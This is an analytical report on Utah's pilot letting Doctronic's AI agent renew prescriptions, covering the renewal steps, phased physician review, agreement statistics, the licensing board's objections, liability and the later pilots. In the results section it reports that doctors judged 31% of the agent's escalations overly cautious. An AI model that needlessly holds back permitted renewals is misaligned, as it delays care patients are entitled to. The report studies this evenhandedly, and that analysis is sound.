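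Clinicians' judgement was not a dependable safeguard in the Kenyan clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert, and rated 92% of its advice definitely or mostly safe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases. The experts thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. An agent that acted on the same advice might have done better on average, but it would also have acted on the 4% that the experts rated unsafe or inappropriate.

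In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE, a text-based conversational system, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE took their history and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. Patients were satisfied, and their attitudes to AI improved. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it supports the system's feasibility but provides little evidence on whether AMIE improves care.

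Studies of AI note-writers, the tools most similar to Hyperscribe, mostly measure the effect on staff. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomised trial in which two such products improved clinicians' well-being, and a multi-site study in which clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an analysis of 23 studies that also found less documentation work, but rates the quality of those studies as generally low. Saving time is a good reason to let software draft a note, but it is not evidence that the software should send a prescription.

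Hospitals are expanding their use of agents based on similar measures. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December that the institute would introduce a voice agent at all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, which could free nurses for the sickest patients. To find out whether it does, the institute would have to count how many callers with urgent symptoms reached a nurse and measure how long they waited.

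## Utah's pilot of prescription renewal by AI

Utah has agreed to let an AI agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, a treatment decision that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. The agent may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, and only if a clinician has already prescribed them. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, but the later phases would drop that step.

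### How the state set its own rules aside

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, to learn whether the rules should change. Utah created a sandbox for AI in 2024, with an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. To waive a rule, the office needs the signature of the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ). In this pilot, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

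The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, but Deseret News (2026) reported that the service had gone live the previous December. The parties had signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) on 23 and 24 October 2025.

Under the agreement, the division will not treat the agent's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure. The agreement also exempts the agent from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision point, so reviewers should be able to reconstruct a case, but patients may find it harder to show their own doctors what the agent asked.

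Sherman (2026), in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, counted four states with sandboxes for health care AI in June (Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah) and seven more with bills pending. Sherman asks who should grant permission, since in Utah the AI office did so rather than the medical board.

### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient in a small town has no refills left of losartan, a blood pressure drug, and cannot get an appointment for six weeks. The agreement sets out these steps:

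1. Identity. The patient opens an account and proves who they are through an outside verification company. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), this takes an identity document and a selfie, and the service costs $4.
2. Prescription. The patient photographs the bottle or its label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the account.
3. Pharmacy record. The agent checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it must send the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
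4. Questions. The agent confirms the exact drug and dose, and asks why the patient takes it, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and overdue blood tests.
5. Decision. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it escalates the case to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to one of the company's doctors. But if the agent can't read the label or confirm the patient's identity, it only apologises and gives an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label could run out of tablets without the case counting as an escalation.

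The third step is a limited check because Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied but not what has happened to the patient since. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, lists what a full health record could add, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings and hospital discharge notes. If a hospital doctor had told the losartan patient last week to stop the drug because of high potassium, the prescription could still look active, and the agent would depend on the patient to mention the doctor's instruction.

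The office considered requiring patients to give access to their full record or have a free video visit with a doctor before renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to do one of these and note why any decline. Its main argument was that ordinary care often does no better. Busy clinics approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. The office also worried that a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

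The memo acknowledges that this comparison is weak. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, but the agent can do neither. The pilot also covers long-term illness, where past records matter most.

### Exclusions and riskier drugs

The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only the drugs on a list attached to the agreement, which had 192 entries at signing. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache remedies. That leaves 190 entries, the same number as in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, though the agreement leaves that number to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

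According to the memo, the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful, because the same memo asks for recent blood tests before the agent renews some drugs that are on the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, it proposes:

- questions about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, with any "yes" going to a doctor;
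- a first renewal of only 30 days;
- a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that;
- current laboratory results on file before any release.

The list also contains ticagrelor, which works much like clopidogrel and also raises the risk of bleeding, but the proposal doesn't name it. A safeguard that names drugs one by one can miss similar drugs. A rule for the whole class would be safer, and the memo recommends one for heart rhythm drugs.

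### Three phases of review

Under the signed agreement, doctors would review the agent's work less closely as the number of patients grew:

- Phase one: a doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives anything.
- Phase two: the agent sends renewals directly, and doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- Phase three: doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

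Press accounts differ on the later phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample.

The state has since tightened the requirements for moving from phase one to phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The list sorts drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, phase one would need at least 2,250 prescriptions in total, and good results with allergy tablets could no longer help qualify blood thinners for phase two.

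Doctronic must report every month how many renewals the agent approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about, and must include a random selection of anonymised cases. It must also report any harm it learns of, and send a final report within 30 days of the pilot's end. Some harm may go unreported because the company never learns of it. For example, a patient who faints at home after a renewal may tell a family doctor who has never heard of Doctronic.

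The agreement's biggest gap is that it names the measures for each phase but sets no passing score. By contrast, in Utah's second renewal pilot, with Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the agent's decisions to have doctors' agreement in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion's agent handles only psychiatric maintenance drugs and must stop if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

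### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither its article nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Readers therefore can't calculate how precise the percentages are from these articles. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 requests to make them easier to compare.

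| What happened | Share reported | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of these | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor found renewal appropriate | 6% of these | 43 |
| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information given | 3% of these | 22 |
| Agent escalated the case | 28% | 280 |
| Doctor found the escalation appropriate | 69% of these | 193 |
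| Doctor found it overly cautious | 31% of these | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with the agent in about 85% of all requests (655 + 193 = 848). Most of the other cases were unnecessary escalations, which did no harm beyond taking up a doctor's time and delaying the patient. The 22 cases matter most because, without prior review, the agent would have sent those renewals to a pharmacy even though two doctors thought it had too little information.

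The state's other headline figure, 97%, combines the first two rows of doctors' verdicts. A second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Had second doctors also checked the 655 renewals that the first approved, they might have questioned some. The 91% is therefore the fairer measure, and it would fall short of Legion's 98% test if the state counted agreement the same way.

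Supporters had earlier cited a much higher number. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), the state said that Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Doctronic's proposal cites a similar figure, 99.2%, from a study that the company's founders co-wrote on 500 urgent-care video visits. That figure measures how often the agent and the clinicians agreed on treatment plans for new complaints, not on whether someone should stay on a drug. They gave the same leading diagnosis in only 81% of those visits.

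### What agreement with the company's own doctors can show

The agent's agreement with the doctors is useful evidence that it wasn't failing badly. An agent that routinely renewed drugs for people with dangerous side effects would probably have scored far below 91%, provided the side effects came up in the conversation. The comparison also showed that the agent erred towards too much caution, which is better in a new system than too little.

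But the doctors judged each renewal on the information that the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a recent fall, or the patient forgot to mention one, the agent and the doctor could both make the same mistake. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, raised this at a meeting in May. The agreement rate can't reveal such mistakes, however many doctors review the cases.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to reach phase two. Even without pressure, automation bias could lead them to approve too readily. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This suggests that the agent is consistent with these doctors, but they could all miss the same problems if they read the same incomplete history.

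In a stronger test, independent doctors would decide on each renewal using the patient's full chart, without seeing the agent's recommendation. Evaluators would then compare the doctors' decisions with the agent's and follow the patients for several months. The state has started an independent review of the data, which could establish whether Doctronic reported its results correctly, but to determine whether the renewals were right, the reviewers would need information that the agent never had.

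The benefits are just as uncertain. Supporters cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing doses, including cost and side effects, so it doesn't show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. About three months into the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported only anecdotes of benefit, such as service in several languages and at night.

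The same page reports no serious safety incidents and says the disagreements between the agent and doctors carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### What 250 patients can rule out

If phase one ends with no serious error in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of not appearing.

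Even the 1.2% upper limit is too optimistic, because if the agent recommends renewal for 72% of 250 patients, the test includes only about 180 renewals, which raises the limit to 1.7%. The state's newer rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 100 people account for 250 prescriptions, the cases aren't independent and provide weaker evidence than 250 different patients would.

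Phase one also tests the agent and a doctor together, so if no patient is harmed, that may be because of the doctor. To judge the agent itself, the state would have to count its serious errors before doctors correct them, and wait long enough for slow harms, such as declining kidney function, to appear.

Phase two would add much more evidence, since finding no serious errors in 1,250 independent patients would put the upper limit on the rate of serious errors at 0.24%, or about one in 400. Phase three adds less than it seems to. If an agent renewed 5,000 prescriptions a month and made ten serious errors among them, a 5% sample of 250 renewals would miss all ten errors in about six months out of ten. Reviewers would do better to sample high-risk drugs, such as blood thinners, more heavily than low-risk ones, such as vitamins.

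### The licensing board asks for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the division that signed the agreement, but its members learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each renewal is a new clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without this review, they said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

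The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting, but offered it a role in reviewing the data and future proposals.

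The board corrected the procedural fault on 21 May by voting unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Two members explained why they had not signed it, and other members objected less to AI than to the way the state had introduced it. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) had already backed the call for suspension. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to urge strong safeguards and physician oversight.

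At a special meeting on 18 June, recorded in the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), board member James Sutton complained that the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it. The national federation of medical boards said at the meeting that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and doesn't cover autonomous use. The board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group that meets regularly and comments on new proposals.

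The state had the better argument on suspension, since stopping a service in which doctors approved everything would have prevented few errors. That argument will no longer apply when phase two begins. The board was right about consultation, as the drug list shows. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch, yet the office proposed removing flecainide only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about drugs on it. Doctronic itself had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the medical board.

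### Who is responsible for a wrong renewal

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, examined the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. Mello thought the pilot deserved serious analysis because many patients struggle to get renewals, and credited it with meaningful safeguards. But Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises two main objections: the pilot launched with little evidence and no plan for an independent evaluation, and Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. Mello also warned that patients would lose a reason to see a doctor, because doctors often use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a check-up.

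Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state's agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but a company could have cited its terms in court. In the May memo, the office proposed that for renewals the first two clauses be deleted and the cap no longer apply. According to the FAQ, companies in the sandbox may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or show that they can pay claims themselves.

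Every renewal also goes out under a doctor's name and licence. The FAQ presents this doctor as accountable and says professional standards are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 agreement, in which the division promises not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that relied on the agent, as long as the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

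Suppose that in phase three the agent renews a blood thinner for a patient who had a stomach bleed last month, and the patient dies. The family could sue Doctronic, and the state could end the agreement without a reason. But under the 2025 terms, the doctor named on the prescription, who never saw the case, would face no action against their licence. It would be unfair to punish them for a decision they didn't make. A pharmacist would still know from the prescription whom to call, but couldn't tell from it who had judged the renewal safe.

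Doctronic's liability matters more because the signer of a renewal no longer faces professional discipline. The agreement also requires the company to cover any claims against the two state bodies that arise from Doctronic's work. A hospital that let an agent renew prescriptions could ask its vendor for similar protection.

### The FDA, and whether an agent needs a licence

A state can waive its own rules but not the FDA's rules on medical devices. Doctronic considers its agent part of medical practice, which states regulate. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that some experts think the agent falls under the FDA's authority, and that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

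*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried on a Utah radio station's site, reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. That lets the pilot continue, but it isn't an approval, because it doesn't mean the FDA has examined the evidence for the AI agent. The FDA could also change its mind.

Eric Bressman, who has proposed licensing clinical AI, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". The state denies this because its agreement covers only one company, one product and one set of tasks, for a fixed period. Both descriptions are partly true, since the agent has a licence's most important effect, permission to decide, but has not completed the standard examinations and supervised training required of doctors.

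Utah is considering a more permanent system. Its slides for the board list four options: AI that works under a collaborating physician, a form of physician licence, permission based on clinical trials, and oversight throughout a product's life. Under the licence model, the FDA would evaluate the agent's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

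Licensing would hold every company to the same test and give regulators a licence they could withdraw. But an agent could change after it was licensed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors had judged many escalations too cautious. That change could also lead the system to approve some renewals that a doctor should have reviewed. The office said of reducing overcaution, "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

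### From one company to five

In October 2026, Utah added three pilots. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reported that all three could eventually provide care without human review. Including Doctronic and Legion, five companies now have pilots in Utah.

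The acne pilot is the largest step, because the agent diagnoses a condition and chooses a drug instead of renewing a clinician's prescription. The company, Nolla Health, may treat only adults with milder acne, and only with creams and gels. Its agent must refuse or escalate pregnant patients and severe cases. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the starting price as $4.99 a month.

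| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Review before sending | One doctor, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | One doctor, for 250 requests | Two doctors independently, for hundreds of cases |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | More than 98% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |
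| Next stage | Every decision for 1,000 patients, reviewed afterwards | 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly review afterwards |
| Long-term review | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

The state appears to have learned from its first contract. Nolla's two reviewers assess every case independently, which avoids the bias in Doctronic's 97% figure. According to the FAQ, a critical failure or severe injury in the new care pilots must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and the agent then automatically loses its autonomy until further notice. Doctronic's original agreement has no such deadline.

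Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Utah's expansion doesn't quite fit that description, because each new use has its own agreement and, for Nolla at least, stricter tests. But there is still pressure to expand further. Pavelle wants to add diabetes and weight-loss injections to Doctronic's list, and Oskowitz imagines agents that order tests and interpret the results, so that one doctor could manage thousands more patients.

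The state has also answered Mello's call for independent evaluation, at least formally. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state announced outside evaluators together with the October pilots, and that outsiders will have to vet future proposals before approval. The state now lists Mello among its health care AI advisers.

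Doctronic's move to automatic prescription renewal has taken longer than the company hoped. In July it expected the change soon, but after seven months the pilot was still in phase one. Its website advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which the agreement allows only from phase two. The FAQ already covers the October pilots but contains no announcement of phase two and no findings from the independent review. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and according to the FAQ, the office decides whether to continue it. The main public evidence in December 2026 therefore still comes from renewals that a doctor approved.

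Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Their charts contain the blood tests and discharge notes that Surescripts lacks. If they let evaluators compare those charts with the agents' decisions, the state could find out how many approved renewals a fully informed doctor would have refused.
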